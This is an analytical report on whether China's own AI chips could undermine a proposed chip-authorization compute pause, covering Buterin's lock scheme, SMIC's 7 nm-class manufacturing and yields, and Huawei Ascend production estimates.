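# How much frontier AI training China could sustain on its own chips outside a compute pause

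## What is a chip-authorization pause, and which chips would escape it?

A chip-authorization pause is a proposed way to slow AI development by switching off the chips companies use to train their models. Industrial AI chips would run only while they kept receiving signed permission from a group of international bodies. If those bodies stopped signing, the chips in every data center would stop computing at the same time. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed a version in January 2025.

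Such a scheme controls only the chips that contain the lock. China designs and manufactures its own AI chips, and it also holds foreign chips without locks. If China stayed out, Chinese companies could keep training models on those chips while everyone else paused. Whether that would ruin a pause or only shorten it depends on how much computing power China has. In this report, "members" are the countries whose chips fall under the scheme, and "unlocked compute" means the chips that keep running when the signatures stop.

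### Buterin's proposal

In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) preferred to regulate AI through legal liability for the people who use, deploy or build it. He would turn to hardware only if he became convinced that the world needed something stronger. The goal would then be to be able to cut the compute available worldwide by roughly 90–99% for one to two years at a critical moment, to give people time to prepare.

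Manufacturers would build a trusted component into each new piece of industrial AI hardware. Each week, the component would need digital signatures from three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties, to let the hardware run for another week. (A digital signature is a number that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that any person or chip can check.) If any signature were missing, the hardware would stop, so each body would have a veto.

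The signatures would also not be tied to particular devices, so nobody could authorize a favored user's chips without authorizing all the others. Buterin adds that the chips could require a cryptographic proof that the signatures had appeared on a public blockchain, which would prevent anyone from passing them along privately. He wants to rule out selective authorization because he thinks armed forces are the most likely source of an AI catastrophe, and he expects governments to exempt their own armed forces from any ordinary safety rule.

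If the bodies can only authorize all the locked chips or none of them, a pause cuts the world's compute by the share that carries the lock. (They could sign for one week in ten, which would cut the locked chips' work by 90% over time, but every owner would still get the same week.) Buterin deliberately exempted the remaining 1–10% of compute because he wanted to avoid putting kill switches in consumer laptops or coercing small countries. A large country with its own AI chip industry is a different sort of exception, and it fits within the 90–99% target only if its share of the world's compute is small.

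His other arguments are practical. The capability places little burden on developers until somebody uses it, and inspectors could check for the component at random. Compute has mattered across several generations of AI, so a rule about hardware should stay useful longer than a rule about the cost of a training run. Having to go online every week is also annoying enough that people would resist extending the scheme to consumer devices. He does not claim that the scheme would last, because a laptop will probably be able to do what a supercomputer could do five years earlier.

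When a critic later called the idea naive without military enforcement, Buterin replied that the important decisions would come before the dangerous period. A defector would then have to manufacture new hardware, which takes months, whereas under other schemes it could secretly flip a few switches. (Coinlive carried the reply via PANews, so the wording may not be exactly his.) This is a good answer for a country that buys its chips, but a much weaker one for a country that already manufactures unlocked chips, because it would have finished those months of preparation before the pause began.

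In July 2025, Buterin (2025) wrote in *My response to AI 2027* that the least intrusive and most robust way to slow risky AI probably involves a treaty on the most advanced hardware, and that military actors would push for exemptions which the other parties must refuse. According to Stocktwits' *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call To Pause AI* (2025), he responded that December to US senator Bernie Sanders' call for a moratorium on data centers by saying he preferred building a "pause button" of the same 90–99% size for use if the risks grew. Srugim's *הקריאה למאסק וצוקרברג*, a Hebrew news report, also describes conditions agreed in advance that would trigger a temporary halt, such as a global pandemic, a jump in unemployment from automation, or signs that people were losing control of the technology.

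The Stocktwits headline makes Buterin sound opposed to slowing down now, but in a later post, on November 8, 2026, he called a slowdown in "compute hyper-scaling" a net good. *Crypto Bubble Check* (Frances, 2026) quotes part of the post. He reasoned that algorithms keep improving, so within four years today's data centers will be able to do what bigger ones could do in two, and the world loses little by waiting. The same reasoning poses a problem for a pause that leaves a country out, because a country that keeps its chips running gets better models from them every year even if it never adds more.

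### How far such locks exist

Nobody has a working chip-authorization mechanism. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) sorted 20 proposed mechanisms by how close engineers are to building them, from "currently deployable" to "speculative". He found that the mechanisms a treaty would need most, including hardware-embedded enforcement, are the least mature. He rates on-chip metering, in which the chip counts its own operations and can halt at a limit, as "requires R&D", meaning it is technically plausible but lacks a working prototype.

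The designs on paper are fairly detailed. One by Petrie, which Ansari summarizes, scatters thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each of which checks a license and can shut off circuitry the chip needs to work. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand blocks would need at most 400 million, about half a percent of the 80 billion on an Nvidia H100, the AI chip usually used for comparison. That takes up little silicon, but physical security may be an obstacle because the blocks sit exposed across the surface of the chip. A second design puts a single "guarantee processor" in a tamper-proof enclosure, where it monitors everything that enters and leaves the AI chip. This is easier to protect physically, but it creates a single point of failure, and nobody has published how much it would slow the chip. A third would reuse the performance counters that the H100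 already has. Ansari considers this the cheapest route and the weakest against a determined owner, because firmware can access the counters and their designers meant them for debugging.

Buterin's version would need further work, because Petrie's blocks generate random numbers as part of checking a license. A license that must match a random number from one chip authorizes only that chip, which Buterin wants to make impossible. The international bodies would instead have to sign something common to all chips, such as the number of the week, and each chip would need a trustworthy way to detect when a week had passed. None of this looks impossible, but someone has to build it and have skilled attackers test it.

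Ansari cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that the leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop such chips, and that the chips would take another 4 years to become widespread enough. If the firms had started in April 2026, when his paper came out, they would reach that point between late 2031 and 2034. A full-depth pause before 2030 would therefore need a much faster program, or would have to rely on ordinary law to switch off the chips that have no lock. He also points out that the scheme depends on a few companies making nearly all the advanced chips, and that this concentration may not last until development is finished.

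A rival approach needs no signatures. In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed a "hardwired pause" of about ten years, in which manufacturers would stop making chips that can train new models and instead make chips that can only run existing ones. Two of the researchers, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, explain it in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, an article by members of the group, adds that states would phase out the older training chips once enough of the new ones existed. The plan relies on chokepoints such as ASML, the only supplier of the most advanced lithography machines. Like Buterin's scheme, it depends on manufacturers, so whoever can make training chips without the pause members' suppliers can decline to join. Both proposals are hypothetical for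 now, and Nautilus notes that the American and Chinese governments have so far refused to slow AI through regulation.

### Four kinds of hardware

This kind of lock is part of a chip's circuitry, so it cannot be added after the chip is made. The closest substitute for existing chips would be a firmware update, but the owner would have to install it and leave it in place. A Chinese company outside the scheme has no reason to do either.

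This matters inside the member countries too. Suppose the world's stock of AI compute doubles every year, no chips are retired, and every new chip carries the lock from some date on. Half of the stock would be locked after one year, 87.5% after three years, 90% after about three years and four months, and 99% after more than six and a half years. The doubling is only an illustration, and faster growth or earlier retirement would shorten the wait. In the meantime, members would have to order their older machines shut down, and Buterin expects military exemptions to work their way into such orders.

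For China, the machines that matter fall into four groups.

| Hardware | When the signatures stop | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Chips that Chinese companies design and manufacture | Keeps running | China never built the lock in |
| Foreign chips without locks, already in China | Keeps running | The chips predate the lock, and members cannot reach them |
| Foreign chips with locks, which China might import later | Stops | The chips need the weekly signatures |
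| Foreign data centers from which Chinese companies rent computing time | Stops | The machines stand on members' territory |

Unlocked compute means the top two rows. Chinese factories can add to the first every year. Once members sell only locked chips, the second can grow only if smugglers bring in more of the old stock. Otherwise it shrinks as processors fail and spare parts run out.

The table's lower two rows are less certain than they look. An imported chip stops only if its lock withstands a national laboratory with plenty of time and chips to practice on. Ansari argues that such hardware should have to reveal tampering, as in nuclear inspections, rather than resist it absolutely. That standard is sensible between parties that admit inspectors, but it gives the members very little inside a country that has not joined, because nobody would inspect the seals there. Members worried about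 this could stop exporting chips to China altogether, which would be more reliable than locking them.

Stopping the data centers that Chinese companies rent abroad would depend mostly on the host government. In the early years, these data centers would contain many chips made before the lock, and only an order to the operator would stop them. If the host country had also stayed out of the pause, the data center would keep running, and its compute would count toward China's total for as long as Chinese companies could rent it. It is simplest to start with the case where China is the only large country outside the pause.

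### How to count chips and compute

Chip factories print circuits on round silicon wafers, usually 30 centimeters across, and then cut each wafer into rectangular pieces called dies. The H100's die measures about 8 square centimeters, and a wafer has room for roughly 60 dies of that size, including defective ones.

How many transistors fit on a die depends on the process node, the generation of manufacturing technology. Node names such as "7 nm-class" once referred to a measurement on the chip and are now closer to labels, but newer nodes still pack transistors more densely. The H100's 80 billion transistors would need 16 square centimeters at half the density, about twice the largest area that a standard lithography machine can print at once. A manufacturer with only the older node has to use a smaller design or join two dies together.

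A processor also needs data to work on, and AI chips get it from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory dies beside the processor. The H100 has 80 gigabytes of HBM and can read all of it in about 25 milliseconds. Reading the same amount from the ordinary memory of a good server would take about ten times as long, and the processor would sit idle for most of the extra time. A country therefore needs plenty of HBM as well as processor dies to have plenty of AI chips.

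Analysts compare chips of different speeds by converting them into H100-equivalents, based on peak arithmetic speed. A hundred thousand chips with half the H100's peak speed count as 50,000 H100-equivalents. The conversion ignores memory and networking, so two fleets with the same count may perform quite differently.

Training work is measured in FLOP, single arithmetic operations such as one multiplication. An H100 can do about 10<sup>15</sup> of them per second at the precision common in training. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Ten thousand H100s at full speed would pass that threshold in under 12 days. Real training runs achieve only a share of peak speed, called their utilization, because chips wait for data, for each other and for repairs. At 40% utilization, the same chips would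 need 29 days.

### Two limits

Arguments about pauses often confuse how much China can train with how much a pause can achieve without China. The largest training run China could complete depends on the number of H100-equivalents available, their utilization, and how many months their owner can spare them. If the members will not let China overtake them, that limit also determines how much a pause can achieve without China.

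As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the members' best model at the start of the pause took 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, and China can put 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP a year into a single run. If methods didn't change, China would need ten years to match the model. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year, then after two years matching the model would take about 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, which China could nearly manage in a one-year run. The useful length of the pause would drop from ten years to about three, and it would be shorter still if China had several times more chips.

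The depth of a pause is limited for the same reason. If unlocked Chinese chips made up 5% of the world's compute, no set of signatures could cut the world total by more than 95%. Buterin was willing to tolerate leftover compute scattered over laptops and small countries, which could hardly train a frontier model. The researchers behind the hardwired pause estimate in Mint that going significantly beyond current frontier models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra would take hundreds of thousands of chips running for months or years. But a single government could gather 5% of the world's compute into a few sites and use it for one training run, so the members need to know how many chips China has before they can tell how far they can safely cut compute.

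## What can SMIC manufacture, and in what quantity?

Nearly all of China's own AI processors depend on Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), a foundry, meaning that it makes chips to other companies' designs. One of its main customers is Huawei, which designs the Kirin processors for its phones and the Ascend processors for AI data centers. In August 2026 SMIC was still the only Chinese foundry mass-producing 7 nm-class logic, according to Tom's Hardware's *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*. China's output of AI dies therefore depends mostly on how many 7 nm-class wafers SMIC can process, how many dies on each wafer work, and how many of the wafers are used for other chips.

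### Printing fine lines with coarse light

A lithography machine projects a circuit pattern through a mask (a kind of stencil) onto a light-sensitive coating on the wafer, and the factory etches the pattern into the material underneath. SMIC's best machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light with a wavelength of 193 nanometers. In one exposure, they can print parallel lines that repeat about every 80 nanometers, a distance called the pitch. The extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that China cannot buy use a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers and print much finer lines. SMIC's newest chips have features with a pitch of about 32 nanometers, which is far too fine for a single DUV exposure.

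The simplest way around this is to divide the pattern between two masks. The factory prints and etches the first half, coats the wafer again, and prints the second half in the gaps. The second half has to land within a few nanometers of its target, and alignment gets harder with each additional mask.

For the densest layers, one method avoids most of the alignment problem. The factory prints lines farther apart than the circuit needs and coats them with a thin film. It etches the film off the flat surfaces, so that it remains only on the two sides of each line, and then removes the original lines. This leaves two thin walls in place of each line, which halves the pitch. Repeating the process on the walls halves it again. The film's thickness sets the spacing, so the new lines need no separate alignment. But the process produces unbroken stripes, and the factory needs more exposures to cut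 them wherever the circuit has a gap.

In *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) worked out this sequence by cutting open Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor at the research firm SemiAnalysis. The chip's fins, the upright slivers of silicon that carry current through the transistors, repeat about every 32 nanometers, which fits a printed pitch of 128 nanometers halved twice. The lowest layer of wiring has a pitch of 32.5 nanometers and also needs two halvings. The next two layers have pitches of 38 and 40 nanometers and need only one halving. Ahmad and Wagner also cut open a cheap phone chip made on N6, a similar process at the Taiwanese foundry TSMC. Its lower wiring is spaced widely enough that it doesn't need a second halving.

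A layer that needs three exposures occupies the lithography machine for three times as long as a layer that needs one, so SMIC's machines get through fewer wafers. The extra films, etches and cleanings also create more chances to ruin a die. As a hypothetical example, if a process gained 100 steps and each ruined 0.1% of the remaining dies, together they would ruin nearly 10%. Pattern edges also drift out of place, and according to Wccftech's *Huawei’s Kirin 9030 Chip Is Testing The Limits Of DUV-Based Multi-Patterning Lithography*, these errors get steadily worse as a factory pushes the technique. Some of the strain is visible under the microscope. Ahmad and Wagner found that wires in the lowest layer alternate between about 21.5 and 24 nanometers in width, and that the trenches holding them taper more than those in the layers above.

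All of this makes each good die more expensive, but the expense may not stop a government that badly wants the chips. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, another SemiAnalysis report, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) point out that the Dutch company ASML can still sell China an older DUV machine, the NXT:1980. This machine can make 7 nm-class logic, and probably finer, if somebody subsidizes the low throughput and yield. The number of machines and the share of working dies limit production more than price does.

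### From N+1 to N+3

SMIC's 7 nm-class process has gone through three generations. The first, N+1, was shipping by 2022. N+2 appeared in 2023 in the Kirin 9000S, with which Huawei resumed making its own phone processors after US export controls cut it off from TSMC. heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology* mentions the common view that N+2 closely copies TSMC's N7. Huawei used N+2 for two more phone chips before moving to N+3 with the Kirin 9030. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identified the new process in a teardown that December.

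Teardowns give fairly decisive evidence that SMIC's N+3 process is 7 nm-class, though some people describe it as 5 nm-class. Nikkei Asia's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output* calls it an enhanced 7 nm node that SMIC intends to perform like a 5 nm one. Ahmad and Wagner measured the circuits that designers repeat across a chip and calculated density as a weighted average, 60% for a simple logic gate and 40% for a flip-flop, which stores one bit. N+3 came to 113.4 million transistors per square millimeter, compared with 107.7 million for TSMC's N6. They estimate that a future N+4 could reach 137.8 million, which would match TSMC's 5 nm process; N+3 is about 18% below that. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* also classes N+3 as a scaled version of SMIC's 7 nm technology that falls significantly short of commercial 5 nm.

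So N+3 is a very good 7 nm-class process, and "5 nm" was SMIC's target. Its wiring pitch makes it look more advanced than it is. At 32.5 nanometers, the pitch is tighter than the 36 nanometers in Intel's latest laptop chips, which come from a far more advanced process. That layer only connects transistors within a single small circuit, and Ahmad and Wagner, who put the comparison in their title, call it a cherry-picked metric.

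The analysts disagree somewhat about where the improvement over N+2 came from. According to Wccftech's account of the TechInsights work, the basic dimensions of the transistors barely improved. But Ahmad and Wagner measured a 9.5% reduction in both the spacing of the transistor gates and the height of the standard circuits. Together those reductions shrink a circuit's area by about 18%, close to the shrinkage they saw in the chip's on-board memory. If nothing else changed, N+2 had a density of about 93 million transistors per square millimeter.

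SMIC is much further behind Nvidia's suppliers. The research institute Epoch AI puts N+3 at 113 million transistors per square millimeter, compared with about 224 million for N3P, the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin processors. Epoch AI expects TSMC's density to stay about twice SMIC's through 2030 as both companies advance. The gap in power efficiency is wider still. In the phone-chip comparison, Apple's low-power core did 20% more integer work than Huawei's fastest core while using 1 watt to the Huawei core's 4.5. Some of that difference comes from better chip design, so the ratio can't be applied to AI processors, but a Chinese data center would probably use more electricity for the same arithmetic.

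N+4 will not change this much. Epoch AI expects it to appear in Huawei's Ascend 970 in late 2028 and to increase density by around 20%. Ahmad and Wagner think that to achieve this, SMIC would have to tighten the second and third wiring layers so much that these layers would probably need two halvings as well, making the step harder than the one from N+2 to N+3. Chinese EUV machines or stacked logic dies might eventually overcome the limit. Until then, most of the growth in China's supply will have to come from processing more wafers, getting more good dies from each one, and designing better processors.

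### How many dies work

A speck of dust or a broken wire in the wrong place can kill a die, and a large die presents a larger target. If fatal defects fall at random with an average density D, a die of area A will have A × D of them on average, and the chance that it has none is

Y = exp(−A × D)

where Y is the yield. Epoch AI works an example from the Kirin 9020, a phone die of 137 mm², by assuming that 70% of these dies work. The defect density is then −ln(0.70) / 1.37, or about 0.26 per square centimeter. A 400 mm² die would have 1.04 fatal defects on average and a yield of about 35%. At 665 mm², the average rises to 1.73 and the yield falls to about 18%.

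Huawei's best chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, joins two logic dies of about 665 mm² each. Many of these dies reportedly came from TSMC, where large dies are less of a problem. The Ascend 950 of 2026 relies much more on SMIC and uses two dies of about 400 mm² each. Epoch AI infers that Huawei chose the smaller dies to improve yield, and the yield arithmetic makes this very plausible.

A wafer holds roughly 80 complete dies of the larger design or 143 of the smaller one. At the yields above, about 14 of the larger dies work, enough for 7 processors, compared with about 50 of the smaller dies, enough for 25. Huawei cut the logic silicon in each processor by 40% and got three and a half times as many processors from a wafer. The smaller area accounts for a factor of 1.8 and the better yield for a further factor of 2.

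Huawei gets more working processors from each wafer by using two 400 mm² dies per processor instead of one 800 mm² die, because it can test the dies first and join only good ones. A wafer gives 25 working processors this way, compared with about 8 if the dies were 800 mm². Without testing, the smaller dies would have no advantage, because the total area exposed to defects is the same. The chance that both dies worked would be 0.35 × 0.35, or 12%, which is also the yield of the single large die.

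The result depends heavily on the assumed 70% phone-chip yield, so the table repeats the calculation for a lower and a higher one. The figures cover only the logic dies and exclude packaging losses.

| If this share of 137 mm² phone dies work | Yield at 400 mm² | Ascend 950s per wafer | Yield at 665 mm² | Ascend 910Cs per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13% | 9 | 3% | 1 |
| 70% | 35% | 25 | 18% | 7 |
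| 90% | 74% | 53 | 60% | 24 |

There is very little evidence for choosing one row over another. *Китай нарастит производство передовых чипов в 5 раз за 2 года?* (2026), on the Russian trade site MForum.ru, reports a rumored yield of 30% for SMIC's 7 nm process, but gives no source or die size. Without the die size, the number is nearly useless. If 30% of phone dies work, then only 3% of 400 mm² dies do, and making AI chips would be close to hopeless. If the rumor refers to the 665 mm² Ascend die, then 78% of phone dies work, and SMIC is doing considerably better than in Epoch's example.

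Other sources describe SMIC's yields without giving numbers. Patel and colleagues call them poor. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) expects low yields on dies much larger than a phone chip, and concludes that N+3 is not a viable process for data-center AI. That may be true commercially, since a 13% yield would ruin a company that had to compete with TSMC on price. But it would still give a government nine processors per wafer, and the Chinese government has an obvious reason to pay for them. Official figures are unlikely to settle the matter, because SMIC avoids describing any of its facilities as "advanced", an executive told Nikkei Asia.

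SemiAnalysis's forecasts offer an indirect check. Patel and colleagues wrote that a single-digit percentage of SMIC's advanced capacity could produce more than a million Ascend dies. If they meant a million a year, then 9% of 60,000 wafers a month is about 65,000 wafers a year, each of which must supply at least 15 good dies. For the larger die, that is a yield of about 19%, near the middle row of the table. But this forecast is a model's output, and elsewhere they write that 20,000 wafers a month would produce "millions" of Ascend dies per month. That can't be right for the 665 mm² die, because 20,000 wafers have room for only 1.6 million of them even if every die works, so they may have meant per year.

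The formula could be wrong in either direction. Real defects tend to cluster, which puts several on some dies and leaves more dies with none, so large dies have a higher yield than the formula predicts. AI chips also consist largely of identical blocks, and designers can switch off the broken ones. Nvidia sells its main version of the H100 with 132 of 144 blocks enabled. But some dies without a fatal defect run too slowly or too hot to sell.

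The example also mixes two processes. The Kirin 9020 is made on N+2, while Epoch AI and Nikkei Asia place the new Ascend chips on N+3, which is newer and more complicated. If N+3 had 50% more defects than N+2, the 400 mm² die would yield 21% and a wafer would produce 15 processors. That is still twice as many as a wafer of 910Cs yields on N+2, so the argument for small dies holds even if the exact numbers are wrong.

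### How many wafers

Published estimates of China's advanced capacity differ by more than a factor of two for roughly the same time. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues estimated that SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below would reach 45,000 wafers a month by the end of that year, and called the figure conservative. In February 2026, two people told Nikkei Asia that China was making fewer than 20,000. Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years* compared the two figures and added a third from the bank UBS, which counts even the much older 28 nm generation as "advanced".

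| Source and date | What it covers | Recent level (wafers a month) | Forecast or target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | SMIC, 7 nm and below | 45,000 (end of 2025) | 60,000 in 2026; 80,000 in 2027 |
| Nikkei Asia, February 2026 | China, 7 nm and 5 nm-class | under 20,000 | 100,000 in one to two years; another 500,000 by 2030 |
| UBS, via Tom's Hardware, early 2026 | China, 28 nm and below | 30,000–50,000 (2025) | 50,000–60,000 or more in 2026; 150,000–160,000 by end of 2027 |

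Tom's Hardware treats the 30,000–50,000 in the UBS row as existing capacity, but UBS wrote of "capacity expansion", which could mean the amount China adds each year. That reading would fit better with a target of 150,000 or more by the end of 2027. Under either reading, the definition is too broad for us to infer much about AI dies.

The first two rows may both be roughly right. SemiAnalysis models capacity, the number of wafers the installed machines could process, whereas Nikkei's sources described output, which can fall below capacity when a production line lacks a few tools. SMIC's co-CEO, Zhao Haijun, told investors in early 2026 that the company had bought some key equipment early but did not yet have the machines that go with it, so some of that equipment might not be part of a working production line that year. He did not say which processes were affected. Until better evidence appears,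 a reasonable range for 2026 is 20,000 to 60,000 wafers a month, and the upper half depends on SMIC completing its lines.

Even the bottom of that range could supply logic for far more processors than China has the memory to complete. At the middle yield in the table, every 1,000 wafers a month that SMIC devotes to the Ascend 950 supply logic for about 300,000 processors a year, so all 20,000 would supply enough for 6 million.

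The target of 100,000 wafers is ambitious but imaginable. SemiAnalysis forecasts 80,000 in 2027, and SMIC has benefited from gaps between American export controls and those of other countries. Patel and colleagues explain that when the United States restricts a type of machine, Japan and the Netherlands often follow six months later or not at all, and Chinese companies use the delay to order years' worth of equipment.

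The target of an additional 500,000 wafers a month by 2030 rests on one person's word, and Nikkei itself doubts that China can get the equipment. In the second quarter of 2026, SMIC shipped the equivalent of 2.9 million of the smaller 20-centimeter wafers, according to Tom's Hardware. That is about 430,000 full-size wafers a month across all its processes, most of them old and easy. Meeting the target would therefore mean adding advanced capacity in four years that exceeds SMIC's entire present output. Zhao expected SMIC to add about 40,000 full-size wafers a month during 2026, again across all processes. At that rate, adding 500,000 would take more than twelve years. A simpler projection extends the growth in SemiAnalysis's figures, where monthly advanced capacity rises by 20,000 wafers each year, and gives about 140,000 a month at the end of 2030.

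Factories outside SMIC could raise these numbers. Huawei bought almost no chipmaking equipment in 2022 but spent $7.3 billion on it in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. It also has a toolmaker, SiCarrier, that copies foreign machines. Patel and colleagues cited reports that Huawei's own factories could together overtake SMIC by 2026. That had not visibly happened by August 2026, when SMIC was still the only Chinese foundry in mass production at 7 nm, though Huawei has good reason to keep its progress secret. Nikkei Asia links two companies to Huawei. PengXinWei runs pilot lines for Huawei's chip development, and Dongguan Guangmao, founded in late 2023, aims to make chips more advanced than 10 nm.

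Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry, may add capacity sooner. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to Hua Hong on the government's orders. The license saves Hua Hong years of development, but it still needs the machines, and a new factory usually starts with lower yields than the one whose process it copies.

### Who gets the wafers

Huawei cannot have all of this capacity. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) counts fifteen companies seeking it, and demand is rising. In a June 2026 Bloomberg Intelligence survey cited by Tom's Hardware, Chinese technology executives planned to spend 46% of their AI processor budgets on domestic chips over the following year, up from 30%. Cambricon, one of Huawei's main rivals, had meanwhile more than doubled its half-year revenue.

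Central and local governments help determine how much manufacturing capacity each chip designer receives, two people told Nikkei Asia, and Huawei gets the most support. Cambricon comes next, then Alibaba's chip arm T-Head, the server maker Sugon, and smaller designers such as Moore Threads and MetaX. This allocation has little effect on China's total computing power, except that some designs get more computing from each wafer than others. It may matter more during a pause, because a government that already allocates factory capacity could direct all of it to one processor and one training project.

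SMIC's high overall factory utilization does not prove that its 7 nm lines are full. Its factories ran at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026, but Zhao attributed the surge in demand mainly to chips other than CPUs and GPUs, such as the power-management parts that go into AI servers. *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026), a report in the state-run Global Times, describes the same pattern in the third quarter, with faster growth than SMIC expected in power-management, specialty memory and controller chips. Much of this work can run on older lines.

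Phone chips compete with AI dies for the same lines. In 2025 SMIC gave Ascend a fairly small share of its advanced capacity because phone dies, being small, had better yields and were better business. Under the assumptions above, a wafer yields about 320 working phone processors, so supplying 10 million phones takes about 2,600 wafers a month for a year. The same wafers would provide the logic dies for nearly 800,000 Ascend 950s. Huawei sells tens of millions of phones a year, and a government that cared enough about AI could claim a good part of that capacity without building new lines, although the existing ones would need time to switch.

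SMIC faces less demand than it otherwise would because TSMC still makes chips for Chinese companies. Oppo and Xiaomi have their phone processors made in Taiwan, and Patel and colleagues believe that Huawei also gets its server CPUs and network switches from TSMC, through shell companies. If the members combined a pause with a complete ban on making chips for China, all of these products would need another manufacturer. Phone processors could wait, but AI processors cannot train a model without CPUs and switches, so SMIC would have to allocate wafers to those before it could expand Ascend production.

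## How many AI processors does China produce, and how much compute do they add?

Huawei supplies most of China's domestically made AI compute. Its 2026 output is probably 1.2–1.5 million Ascend processors. Most have about half the arithmetic speed of an Nvidia H100, so together they provide roughly 700,000–900,000 H100-equivalents. The other Chinese designers ship about as many processors as Huawei, but theirs are weaker. They raise the national total to perhaps 0.9–1.3 million H100-equivalents, compared with about 23 million for Nvidia in the same year.

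None of these numbers is solid. Huawei does not publish its production, and outside estimates often count different things under the same name.

### Huawei's processors

Huawei sells two versions of its current chip, the Ascend 950PR and the 950DT, which share the same logic dies but have different memory. It aims the 950PR at prefill, the stage of answering a question in which the chip processes the whole prompt at once. Prefill needs arithmetic speed because it takes a lot of arithmetic for every byte fetched from memory. Huawei aims the 950DT at training and at decode, the stage in which the chip generates the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Decode needs memory bandwidth because the chip has to read the model from memory again for each token.

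A chip's arithmetic speed also depends on how many bits it uses to store each number. Halving the bits roughly doubles the speed but loses some accuracy. The table gives peak speeds in petaflops, or 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second. The die sizes come from Epoch AI, and most of the other figures come from the roadmap in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs*.

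| Processor | Logic dies | Memory | Bandwidth | Peak speed (petaflops) | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | Two of about 665 mm² | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s | 0.78 at 16 bits | Early 2025 |
| Ascend 950PR | Two of about 400 mm² | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s | 1 at 8 bits, 2 at 4 bits | Early 2026 |
| Ascend 950DT | Two of about 400 mm² | 144 GB (or 96 GB) | 4.0 TB/s | 1 at 8 bits, 2 at 4 bits | Late 2026 |
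| Ascend 960DT | Unpublished | 288 GB | 9.6 TB/s | 2 at 8 bits, 4 at 4 bits | First quarter of 2027 |
| Ascend 960PR | Unpublished | 192 GB | 2.4 TB/s | 2 at 8 bits, 8 at 4 bits | Third quarter of 2027 |

The 910C has no 8-bit floating-point mode, so its entry is a 16-bit speed. I calculated it by dividing the 300 petaflops that Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) gives for the CloudMatrix 384 by the 384 processors in that system.

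The 950PR has half the bandwidth of the chip it replaces. Epoch AI thinks it uses something close to LPDDR, the memory found in phones, because Huawei can't get enough HBM for all its processors.

Huawei has not said how many dies the Ascend 960 will contain. Epoch AI expects SMIC to make it on N+3, the same process as the 950, so doubling the speed would mostly require more silicon in each package. If speed per unit of area stayed the same, the 960 would need about 1,600 mm² of logic, or four dies the size of the 950's. SMIC would then get about half as many processors from each wafer, and Huawei would have to join more dies in each package, with more chances for a defect.

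### Huawei brings the 960 forward

Huawei's rotating chairman David Wang said on September 17, 2026, that the 960DT would launch in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). The 960DT's new date is three quarters ahead of the original target (Ma, 2026, *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread*). The 960PR moved up by one quarter, and its planned 4-bit speed is double that in the earlier plan. The Ascend 970 should follow in 2028 and the 980 in 2029.

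The main projections of Chinese compute predate this change. Epoch AI's projection still has the 960 system arriving in the fourth quarter of 2027. The SemiAnalysis forecasts by Patel and colleagues are a year older and express future output in 910Cs.

The 960DT's earlier date may not add to the total compute in those projections, because Huawei is short of memory and a 960DT needs much more of it than a 950DT. The memory in one 960DT would be enough for three of the 96 GB 950DTs that Epoch AI thinks Huawei is building in 2026. A 960DT does twice the arithmetic of one 950DT, so those three would together be 50% faster than the 960DT. The earlier date should still give Chinese companies a better chip for large models, with more memory and bandwidth. The 960PR's faster 4-bit arithmetic mainly helps with running models, and its 8-bit speed, which matters more for training, is still 2 petaflops.

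Huawei's new roadmap lists the later chips as slightly slower at training than they would be if speed doubled with each generation after the 960. The 970 is listed at 3.6 petaflops with 8-bit numbers and the 980 at a provisional 7.2, rather than 4 and 8.

Huawei's launch dates are a poor guide to how many chips it can supply. The 950DT reached Huawei's own cloud service in August 2026, ahead of schedule. But Eric Xu, another of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said the 950DT training systems were still being tested and were due to ship in volume around the end of the year or early in 2027, according to UDN's *華為新 AI 晶片訂單爆發 昇騰 950DT 交貨已排到明年下半年* (2026). Some customers who had ordered in the previous two months would have to wait until the second half of 2027. Huawei also advertises a 950 system with up to 8,192 processors, but the one it showed publicly in July 2026 had 1,024, according to Tom's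 Hardware.

Manufacturing time limits how quickly production can change. JP Morgan estimates that an Ascend takes about eight months from wafer start to finished processor, compared with about three months for similar work at TSMC. If the 960DT takes as long, SMIC must have started wafers by about July 2026, before the announcement, for any chips to ship in March 2027. Even if the 960DT launches early in 2027, it could easily not ship in large volumes until late that year.

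### Why the estimates disagree

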